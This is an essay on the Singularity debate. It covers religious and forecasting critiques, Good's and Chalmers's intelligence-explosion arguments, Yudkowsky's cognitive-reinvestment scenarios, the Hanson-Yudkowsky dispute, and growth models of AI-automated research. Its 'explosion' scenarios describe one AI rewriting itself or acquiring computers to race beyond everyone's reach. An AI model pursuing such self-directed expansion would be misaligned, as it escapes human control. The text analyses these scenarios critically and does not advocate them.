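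Academics argued more carefully that belief in the Singularity was religious. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci traced the belief in transcendent machines and mind uploading to Judaeo-Christian ideas about the end of the world, and named IEEE Spectrum as one of the publications that had spread it. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) argued in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* that believers had neither rational argument nor empirical evidence for their view, and so held it on faith.

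Kurzweil's own language invited the comparison with religion. In the blog post *Coming soon (or not)*, the physicist Richard Jones (2008) quoted a passage from *The Singularity Is Near* in which Kurzweil wrote that evolution moves "inexorably toward this conception of God" but never quite reaches it. Jones pointed out that people have long promised eternal life and an escape from earthly limits. He thought anyone who knows that history should begin by asking what is different this time.

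That is a good question, but it does not refute anything. One of Jones's commenters, signing as Steven, replied that religions have imagined going beyond so many human limits that almost any ambitious technology has a religious parallel. The Bible describes blind people gaining sight, for example, but that is no objection to cataract surgery. Geraci's account may well explain why the Singularity became popular in the West, but a belief can be popular for cultural reasons and also be true. The Bringsjords' charge is more serious because it concerns evidence. To answer it, believers need either Good's argument to be sound or data that support it.

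### The hope of not dying

Zorpette's main accusation was about motive. He wrote that believers predicted fabulous advances "in a period so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". Kurzweil was the obvious target. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, his date for the Singularity, and he took hundreds of supplements a day to improve his chances of living that long. *In the Year 9595*, a later Scientific American column, extended the suspicion to futurists in general, with the wish that one would for once predict the great event for 2525 or 7510.

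Wanting a claim to be true doesn't make it false, but it is sensible to discount an expert's judgement when the expert badly wants a particular answer and nobody else can check the reasoning. The accusation therefore has some force against Kurzweil's dates, but very little against an argument that anyone can examine.

The idea that believers are seeking comfort also fits some of them badly, as Zorpette partly conceded when he noted that some versions of the Singularity don't include immortality. In a 2010 profile in the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve, Yudkowsky asks Kurzweil from the audience whether the Singularity is good or bad and what people can do about it, and Kurzweil has no answer. Yudkowsky thought it could be frightening. Someone who expects the machines to be dangerous is not obviously seeking comfort, although end-times beliefs have always attracted frightened people as well as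 hopeful ones. Sceptics can have motives too. AI researchers, for example, had good reason to want the public to stay calm about their work.

### Whether anyone can forecast such things

A broader objection is that nobody can forecast this kind of change, whatever their motives. In *Googling the Future*, Horner called the enterprise "conceptually and logically flawed" and technological forecasting an essentially fraudulent activity. He noted that Kurzweil wrote that things "will" happen, without a cautionary "may". He connected this to the doctrine of historical inevitability, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had criticised for leaving no room for human freedom. If technology obeys a law of history, people's choices hardly matter, and Horner considered this view an ethical failing as well as a mistake. He also objected that limiting factors apply even to the growth of science, and that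 Kurzweil had mistaken temporary, local trends for a universal principle.

Bostrom had already answered a milder version of the sweeping claim. In a paper on nanotechnology, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz had argued that preparing for the future requires knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, attention to the present and resilient institutions, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom replied that every item on this list involves prediction, because experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and anyone building a resilient institution has to predict which kind will survive.

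He also argued that predictability comes in degrees. A forecaster who can rule out one scenario, or show that one set of probabilities is less reasonable than another, knows something about the future. The distant future is not always harder to predict than the near future. It may be hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to say that she will have arrived after five.

The traveller is easy to predict because we know where she is going, but people disagree about whether anyone knows where technology is going. In response, Bostrom conjectured that if research and development do not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Neither this conjecture nor his case against a permanent plateau helps predict dates.

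Bostrom's reply refutes Horner's general claim, which would make saving for a pension irrational, but it does not answer the two ordinary objections. These objections weaken the accelerating change school most, because its argument depends on past trends continuing. Advocates of an intelligence explosion expect those trends to break, but the feedback loop they predict could also run into a limiting factor.

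### Nanobots, brains and fog

Jones had the most detailed technical objection. Kurzweil expected tiny robots to repair people's bodies and connect their brains to computers. Enthusiasts for this kind of nanotechnology reasoned that if evolution could make molecular machines out of floppy proteins, engineers could do much better with diamond. Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* reproduces the part of Jones's IEEE article where he explains why this does not follow. At the scale of a cell's machinery, water behaves like molasses, fast-moving molecules constantly bombard every component, and surfaces that come close together stick. Proteins are the stickiest and might clog a robot's gears. Soft biological machines work in these conditions, but nobody knew whether rigid ones could. Jones thought rigid machines would have almost no economic importance if they worked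 only in the cold and in a vacuum.

The magazine stated on its contents page that such robots "violate the laws of physics". The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, pointed out that Jones had never claimed this and had written the opposite in his book *Soft Machines*. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, replied on Jones's blog that factories outside the body would build the medical robots, and that a machine able to mass-produce solar cells would pay for itself even if it needed liquid helium. Jones answered that the finished robots would still depend on mechanical parts in a warm, wet environment.

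An intelligence explosion does not depend on who was right. A program that does AI research needs chips and electricity, but not diamond gears. Jones himself could "quite see" how to construct a vision of the Singularity without this kind of nanotechnology.

The neuroscience in the IEEE report has a similarly limited reach. The science writer John Horgan found plenty of experts who thought uploading was hopeless for the time being. Nobody knew how the brain encodes memories, and the neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that it also computes at scales above and below the neuron, so that believers might have underestimated its power by many orders of magnitude. These are serious obstacles to whole brain emulation. They would be obstacles to AI only if engineers had to copy the brain. Two other contributors, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, suggested testing a machine for consciousness by asking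 it for a concise description of a picture, and added that no program came close. AI systems now do this routinely, and their developers did not have to decipher the brain first. (Few people take this as proof that the systems are conscious, but an intelligence explosion does not require consciousness.)

Brooks offered a more useful measure of progress. He wanted a machine with the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old, and guessed that this might take 10 years or 100. AI has clearly passed the language test since then, while dexterity has proved harder. This partly supports Moore's remark about hands, although a program doesn't need hands to write code.

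In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) doubted that human-level AI was close, an objection that does apply to an intelligence explosion. In his field, people can often state a problem exactly without having any idea how to solve it. He had learned to look for an easier question that someone would have to answer first, and AI had many of those. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but before then even the greatest of them "could only stagger a few hundred yards up" and could not see how far away the summit was. Aaronson also suspected that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong goal. Forced to guess, he put human-level AI many centuries or millennia away.

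Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He argued that powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both a hundred years and five years before they were achieved. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of essentially no goal that people had reached through millennia of hard work.

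Yudkowsky's argument is strong, but as he recognised, it also counts against confident optimists. If nobody can judge how far away the singularity is, predicting it for 2045 is unjustified. Aaronson's image of the fog also supports caution about timing, but his guess of centuries or millennia went well beyond what that image supports, and it now looks poor. In *Book Review*, a later review of a book about people who worry about AI, Aaronson did not think any of the main questions about the risk had an obvious answer.

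### One word, several targets

Believers often complained that critics refuted Kurzweil and thought they had refuted everyone. Steven, the commenter on Jones's blog, suggested improving the IEEE articles by replacing "the singularity" with "Ray Kurzweil's personal ideas" throughout. In his reply to Aaronson, Yudkowsky advised people to always separate the three schools when discussing the subject. He had complained elsewhere that Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean that progress would continue "exactly as it has done over the last century".

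The magazine's scorecard listed Bostrom as a true believer who expected the Singularity within 30 years. But as Bostrom pointed out, the same chart correctly quoted him as saying there was less than a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2033.

Jones was unmoved. He said that Kurzweil was by far the most visible spokesman, and that if other believers found him unrepresentative, that was their problem. This is a fair answer from someone writing for a large magazine, but it doesn't refute the other believers' views.

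Few of the objections concern an intelligence explosion specifically. Aaronson's does, and so does Sterling's complaint that nobody had defined intelligence. Hawkins came closest to challenging the idea that machines could repeatedly design smarter machines. If intelligence is largely a product of experience and training, a machine that designs a better brain still has to educate it, and a better design may not shorten that process. Exponential growth of any kind also uses up matter and energy at an exponential rate. Hawkins believed a runaway was impossible. Neither point shows that, but each gives a reason why a runaway might be slow or short.

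### What makes a claim a forecast

Whether the Singularity was a forecast or speculation depends on what counts as a forecast. It seems reasonable to require three things: a stated mechanism, so that people can tell when to stop trusting the forecast; a date or a probability; and an author who can name signs that would count against it. A claim can meet all three requirements and still be false, as Deffeyes's prediction of peak oil was.

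| School | Mechanism | Date or probability | Signs that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Each technology helps to build the next | The Singularity in 2045 | Important technologies fall behind their curves |
| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds arrive by one of several routes | By 2030 for the arrival, nothing for what follows | No such minds by 2030 |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter machines design still smarter ones | None in the strong claim | AI does much of AI research, yet progress does not quicken |

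Accelerating change is the best forecast on paper. Horner objected to the word "will", but that definiteness is partly a strength, since a definite claim is easier to prove wrong. The weakness is in the last column, because Kurzweil did not say which failures would make him give up the date. He allowed for setbacks such as the Great Depression and accepted that every exponential curve eventually flattens. He also plotted so many quantities, from transistor density to the number of mobile phones, that the failure of any one curve need not count against the theory.

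The event horizon school combines a testable forecast with a claim that can't be tested. In the IEEE report, Vinge stood by his old statement that he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, a deadline now about four years away. But one of his routes to the Singularity was for humanity, its networks and its databases to become a superhuman being together. He conceded that there might be no explicit evidence if this happened, so nobody could ever show that it hadn't.

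The school's other claim, that people cannot understand what comes afterwards, is not a forecast of any particular event. Aaronson objected that all computers above a fairly low threshold can simulate one another, only faster or slower, so perhaps people could follow a superhuman mind by replaying its thoughts in "extreme slow motion". This argument is weaker than it looks, because a person could in principle work through every step of a modern program with pencil and paper but would not live long enough to understand what it was for.

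The intelligence explosion has the clearest mechanism but no date. Yudkowsky deliberately left the date out because he thought the timing of research breakthroughs was nearly impossible to predict. This is a weakness, because the claim can't be refuted just by waiting. Adding a probability to a date makes a forecast testable only if the probability is fairly extreme. Bostrom's "less than 50% by 2033" is compatible with almost any outcome. The intelligence explosion is best read as a conditional prediction that if AI comes to do most of the work of AI research, progress will speed up and keep speeding up. In 2008 AI was so far from doing this that nobody could test the prediction, and calling it speculation was understandable. Once AI does a substantial share of that work, observers can check whether progress is speeding up.

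### The same dispute in 2026

The dispute has continued even though AI now does some of this work. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) sums up the believers' current position as three predictions: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each prediction makes a claim about direction and a claim about speed and scale, and Williams is sceptical about the speed and scale. He calls his position "responsible AI scepticism", meaning that it does not dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete, predict that progress is about to stall, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could have.

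A responsible sceptic expects slower self-improvement, more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual social change than believers do. Williams begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and nothing in history has happened as fast as believers predict. But he admits he knows of no decisive argument against them, so sceptics have to allow that they might be right. He also thinks the best sceptical arguments do not dispute the predicted direction of change. Hawkins had taken a similar position in 2008, when he ruled out runaway growth in machine intelligence but expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly.

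Some people dispute the direction. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes a March 2025 AAAI report in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

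Horner's claim that nobody can know such things has also returned. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that forecasts of superintelligence by 2030 are baseless, because nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build a machine smarter than people, and anyone who could would already have built one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that by this reasoning nobody could ever have good grounds to expect an invention before knowing how to make it. AI is a particularly difficult case for Hattiangadi's argument, because developers regularly train systems to do things that they could not have programmed step by step.

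Critics still make much the same religious comparison, but the motive they suspect has shifted from immortality to power. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, likens attending a conference on the dangers of advanced AI to sitting through a service of someone else's faith. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writes of technology "prophets" who claim that superintelligence is inevitable and that they are indispensable.

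The old accusation would not fit many of today's believers. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, responds to the scenario's ending with "Really? Really?" He notes that 2027, which its authors considered the most likely year when they published it, was about six weeks away at the time he was writing, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, had already called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable and said that he had proposed a debate.

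Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disputes only appear to be about the technology itself, and are in fact subjective, philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time. That describes the debate in 2008 better than the one in 2026, because people can now watch AI systems do AI research, which nobody could do in 2008. Much of the disagreement between Williams and the believers is about how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, which they can now try to measure.

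## The argument from machines that design better machines

For decades nobody could measure how much AI sped up AI research, so the case for an intelligence explosion rested on reasoning. Good's original argument is only a few sentences long, and much of the later debate is about an assumption he needed but did not state.

### Good's argument

Good believed that designers would have to understand more about human brains, human thought or both before they could build an ultraintelligent machine. His argument concerns what happens once they have built one:

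1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. If humans designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same is true of that machine and of each of its successors.
6. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

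Chalmers spelled out steps 4 and 5, which Good had left implicit. Step 4 is sound because humans can build the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine can build better things than humans can. Step 5 is weaker because Good defined ultraintelligence by comparison with people, which guarantees that the first machine is a better designer than any human but not that the second is a better designer than the first.

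Even if every machine improves on its predecessor, the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the second 5% more intelligent than the first, the third 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on. However long the series continues, no machine in it will be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that conclusion requires a premise about the size of the improvements.

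### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers's version includes this premise. He labelled his three levels of machine intelligence "AI" (human level), "AI+" (beyond any human) and "AI++" (superintelligence).

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long.

Each premise allows for "defeaters", such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

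He had two arguments for the first premise: the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. AI progress since 2010 has made this premise much easier to accept.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI, because some methods of producing intelligence are hard to extend. Chalmers noted that better sex does not produce cleverer babies, and that a more accurate brain emulation only gets closer to the original brain. Machine learning, which developers use to build today's leading systems, is easier to extend because they can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

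The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If the gains shrink too quickly, capability never reaches that level. The argument depends mostly on this assumption, but none of the 26 articles that responded to Chalmers's paper concentrated on it, which he called a "mild disappointment".

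He defended it only briefly, observing that the relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Thorstad adds that intelligence is not the same as design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. These objections seem right. The example shows that ability can sometimes bring large returns, which is much less than the thesis requires.

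Chalmers responded more convincingly to the objection that nobody has defined intelligence. His argument works for any ability that helps to produce more of itself. Programming is a plausible example. If better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still, programming ability could explode whether or not there is such a thing as general intelligence. Other abilities would not necessarily improve with it, since the gains in programming might help science a great deal but add very little to wisdom.

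### Harder and harder improvements

The main objection to the proportionality thesis is that people make the easiest improvements first. Bostrom argued in 2007 that greater intelligence speeds up progress, but that each further improvement takes more intelligence and labour once researchers have made the easy ones. A feedback loop therefore leads to an explosion only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and keeps doing so long enough to transform the world.

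Thorstad thinks the growing difficulty of research will outweigh the gains from smarter machines. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold, and manufacturers kept pace with Moore's law only by spending far more on research. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI will not remove the problem, because the remaining discoveries will still be harder to make.

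Yudkowsky (2013) had already answered this kind of objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argued that if difficulty rose steeply enough to stop machines from improving themselves explosively, human engineers should have struggled to improve chips exponentially, but they managed it for decades. That record alone is not enough to support his argument, because the engineers' budgets also grew exponentially. But Yudkowsky pointed out that computing power grew faster than the investment behind it.

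Thorstad's figure helps to show how much faster. Chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. If the effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold over that period, each one took about 15% more research than the one before. If AI systems running on those chips had done the research, each doubling would have come sooner than the last as long as doubling the chips raised the systems' research output by more than 15%. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion, and the required gain in this example looks fairly small.

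The example is inconclusive for AI because transistors are not intelligence, new chip factories take years to build however clever the designers are, and ideas for better AI may run out faster than ideas for better chips did. Later modellers have expressed the comparison as a single number, the returns parameter *r*, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

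Thorstad also doubts that hardware translates into intelligence at anything like a constant rate. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponentially more computing power has led to roughly linear gains in performance. This is the best evidence for something like Vinge's logarithmic rule, but how much it weakens the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess ratings, a given gap between two players corresponds to the same chance of winning anywhere on the scale, so a program whose rating rises steadily is multiplying its odds against any fixed opponent. Chalmers conceded that almost any measure of intelligence that makes his argument work could be rescaled so that it fails. The time it takes to reach the next useful advance is a better measure, because rescaling doesn't affect it.

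Performance also depends on software, not just hardware. Deep Blue had a chess rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, by Yudkowsky's figures. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power. Its programmers had found better algorithms, which is what an AI researcher would look for.

Bottlenecks are a harder problem. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. A laboratory could automate all of its thinking and programming and still have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky's best reply is that an intelligent agent, unlike a heap of uranium, will look for ways around an obstacle. That is a reason to expect it to get around some bottlenecks, but not all. A tenfold speedup would still be enormous, but it would fall short of a loop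 that keeps accelerating.

Physical limits matter less at first. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. But signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and Yudkowsky estimates that the brain gives off about a million times more heat per operation than thermodynamics requires. Limits that far above the human level would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, but they wouldn't keep one from starting.

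Thorstad argues against the very ambitious hypothesis that machine intelligence will grow at a sustained, accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten progress only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Someone could agree with nearly all of his paper and still expect a few years of alarmingly fast progress.

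### Faster thought and greater intelligence

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, shares Vinge's doubt that speed alone makes a mind more intelligent, and points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. He imagines a society of minds inside a computer whose owners keep upgrading the hardware. If the upgrades speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see activity that is too fast to follow and eventually looks like noise. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody on either side experiences one.

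For a forecast, the answer hardly matters as long as the machines produce results. Chalmers asks readers to imagine a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years. It might use no idea that a human could not have had, yet Chalmers compares the gap between it and us to the gap between humans and dogs. He also expects some processes in any such world to stay at their old speed, so its inhabitants could compare their own speed with them.

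More practically, Hutter argues that if a mind speeds up and the world around it does not, the mind has more time to reflect on each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of its own thought. The extra reflection should improve its decisions, but probably only up to a limit. An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person but waits just as long for each experiment would be in this position.

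He also considers whether intelligence has a ceiling. It clearly does in noughts and crosses, where no greater intelligence can improve on a perfect strategy. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though no feasible computer could calculate it. Hutter and a colleague had defined intelligence as average performance across all possible environments, weighted towards simple ones, which gives every agent a score between zero and one. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the maximum score, but no real computer can run it. Taken at face value, the existence of a maximum score rules out an intelligence explosion.

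However, the score can be rescaled to remove its upper limit. As a machine's intelligence *I* approaches 1, 1/(1 − *I*) approaches infinity, but rescaling doesn't change the machine. Hutter regards this as a mathematical trick and finds the original scale more plausible. The important question is how far humans are below the upper limit. Hutter doubts that we are close to it but cannot rule it out, while Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of it. If the limit is far above human intelligence, almost everything that believers in an explosion expect could still happen.

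### Copies instead of geniuses

One version of the argument needs no machine smarter than a person. Bostrom's point about copying uploaded brains applies to any software that can do a researcher's job:

1. Some program does the work of a human AI researcher.
2. Copies of the program are quick to make and have all its skills.
3. The number of copies that can work at once depends only on the available computing power.
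4. Better chips and more efficient algorithms allow more copies to run, or the same copies to run faster.
5. The supply of research labour therefore grows with computing power and efficiency, and that labour can work on improving both.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computers to run 50,000 copies of a program that can do their job, each at four times human speed. The copies do as much work as 200,000 people. If they find a way to make the program twice as efficient, the same computers can do the work of 400,000 people, and the copies can use that extra capacity to look for the next improvement. This argument avoids the doubtful step in Good's, that smarter machines design still smarter ones, because the amount of research grows without any copy becoming cleverer.

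Machines could also gain a great deal from thinking faster. Yudkowsky calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and would cover the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. He thought physics allowed this speed for thinking that does not have to wait for the outside world.

But 200,000 researchers do not make 200 times as many discoveries as 1,000. They duplicate one another's work, and identical copies may share the same blind spots. Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is, although he grants that larger societies invent more. Yudkowsky himself suspects that in many fields exponentially growing investment in science has produced only a constant amount of progress each year, because social factors dilute the average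 researcher's contribution as the number of researchers grows. If the same happened with copies, the argument would be much weaker. Copies might coordinate better than people do, but nobody could know that in advance. They and their experiments would also compete for the same computers.

The copying argument makes it very plausible that human-level AI would speed up AI research, but Bostrom's condition still applies. If each improvement in efficiency is much harder to find than the last, the first great increase in labour produces a burst of progress that then fades.

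### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper treats all these routes as forms of one investment. An AI can spend its thinking on getting more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms, all of which provide more thinking to spend. He called the yield the *returns on cognitive reinvestment* and used his earlier comparison with a nuclear chain reaction to describe three possibilities:

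- **Fizzle.** Each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size. Machines as able as von Neumann turn out to be feasible, but millions of them achieve little more than one, and they cost more than they are worth.
- **Combustion.** Each improvement leads to slightly more than one. AI gradually takes over the world's mental work, and economic growth speeds up until the economy doubles every few months.
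- **Explosion.** Each improvement leads to many more, and quickly. One AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, and it races ahead before anyone has had time to build a new chip factory.

The speed of the loop matters as much as its strength. In the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. The reaction could not grow without a small share of neutrons that arrived after a delay, so it doubled only every two minutes, which gave the physicists plenty of time to shut it down. If the prompt neutrons, which arrive almost immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI loop that depends on new data centres and chip factories has a similar delay. It could be self-sustaining and still take years, while a loop that needs only better software could be much faster.

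Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was the evolution of the human brain. Humans have roughly four times as much cortex as chimpanzees, and he judged that they get much more than four times as much practical benefit from their intelligence. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans also did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might expect that if each advance were vastly harder than the last. He thought economic history understates what is possible, because humans could never reinvest the profits of farming or science in bigger brains or faster neurons.

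This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Language and accumulated culture presumably account for much of the human advantage over chimpanzees. And as Yudkowsky acknowledged, natural selection works so differently from engineering that a step that was easy for one may be hard for the other. He listed other processes with quite different returns and concluded that no single historical curve could serve as a model for AI. He presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

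### One project or the whole economy

Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view to Robin Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. The two had argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and their exchange later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected improvements to spread, so that many projects would advance roughly together.

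Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve one another, and keep the results secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The closest real example he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

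Hanson also relied on economic history. Farming and industry each transformed the world economy's growth rate, but neither gave its inventors lasting control, because others could copy them. He thought that information had come to leak more easily over time, partly because of shared standards, and found this reassuring.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of the factors that decide how far a leader pulls ahead, and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped his team but did not make its members smarter. Yudkowsky preferred the example of early humans, who kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not cross into another species. Knowledge does cross borders, which is why China could grow faster than Australia by importing what richer countries had already discovered.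 The disagreement was therefore about whether advances in AI would spread to competitors, as technology does, or stay with the leader, as genetic improvements stay within a species.

In 2013 Yudkowsky described the two extremes in enough detail to compare them with what has happened since.

| | One project races ahead | Growth spreads | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different for projects to share improvements | Similar enough to trade them | Leading systems are mostly large neural networks of a similar kind |
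| Secrecy | Leaders publish little | Developers sell or share most innovations | Leading companies sell access to their models but hide many of the methods |
| Number of leaders | Few | Many | A handful at the front, with many followers |
| Source of progress | The AI's changes to itself | The wider economy and research community | Large companies and their suppliers, with AI doing a growing share of the research |
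| Size of the lead | A few days' lead becomes an unbridgeable gap | Leads stay small | Rivals have repeatedly caught up |

On the whole, Hanson's expectations have been more accurate. Good ideas have spread between companies, progress has needed enormous amounts of chips, data and capital from the wider economy, and no project has moved beyond its competitors' reach. Yudkowsky was closer on secrecy and on the small number of leading projects. In his scenario, an AI that was already rapidly becoming more capable would solve protein structure prediction on its way to building molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that could not improve itself, largely solved the problem in 2020. It was far ahead of its rivals at first, but an academic team came close to matching it within a year, and nobody gained power over the world from it.

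But that record covers the period before AI could do most AI research, and Yudkowsky's prediction was mainly about what would happen afterwards. He argued that if the returns were high enough, the leader would win whatever the other factors were. In his deliberately absurd example, if some trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, the runner-up would be very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. Years of close competition are evidence that the returns have been modest so far, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI systems do the research.

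### The teaching explosion

After a talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out to Chalmers that the argument about designing machines might also apply to teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into a parody of Good's argument, in which a superteacher is someone whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

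Nobody expects teachers to set off an intelligence explosion by training better teachers. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the human brain eventually limits the gains. AI researchers, unlike teachers, can enlarge, redesign and copy the "brain" they work on. But these advantages are specific to AI, while the form of the argument is the same in both cases, so the form alone cannot show that an explosion will happen.

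Reasoning does establish that if AI's capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and no bottleneck intervenes, progress will keep accelerating until it reaches some limit. Even Thorstad does not call this physically impossible. Whether the condition holds depends on how much a better AI adds to research output and how much harder each improvement is than the last. Neither quantity follows from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, so people have to estimate both from evidence.

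## Models of how strong the feedback loop is

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of growth in which research produces new technology, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt his model by letting machines do the research.

### The growth equation

Applied to AI software, the model is

g = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

- A is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given set of chips can do. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher.
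- E is research effort, which is roughly the number of researchers at work, human or artificial.
- g is the growth rate of A.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only 1.52 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A slows further progress by 29%. If β is 1.2, it slows progress by 56%.

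With a constant number of human researchers, E stays the same while A rises, so growth slows. Now suppose that AI takes over all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the supply of AI labour as the number of chips multiplied by their software efficiency, which means that E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives

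g ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency now doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier improvements, which divides the pace by 2^β. Growth accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1, is exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

The ratio also tells researchers what to measure. While growth is steady, extra effort must exactly offset extra difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. It follows that r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1.)

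### Three worked cases

In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months.

| λ and β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take | All doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.52 times as long | 21 years | 61 years | for ever |
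| 0.6 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times as long | 3.2 months | 45 months | about 90 months |
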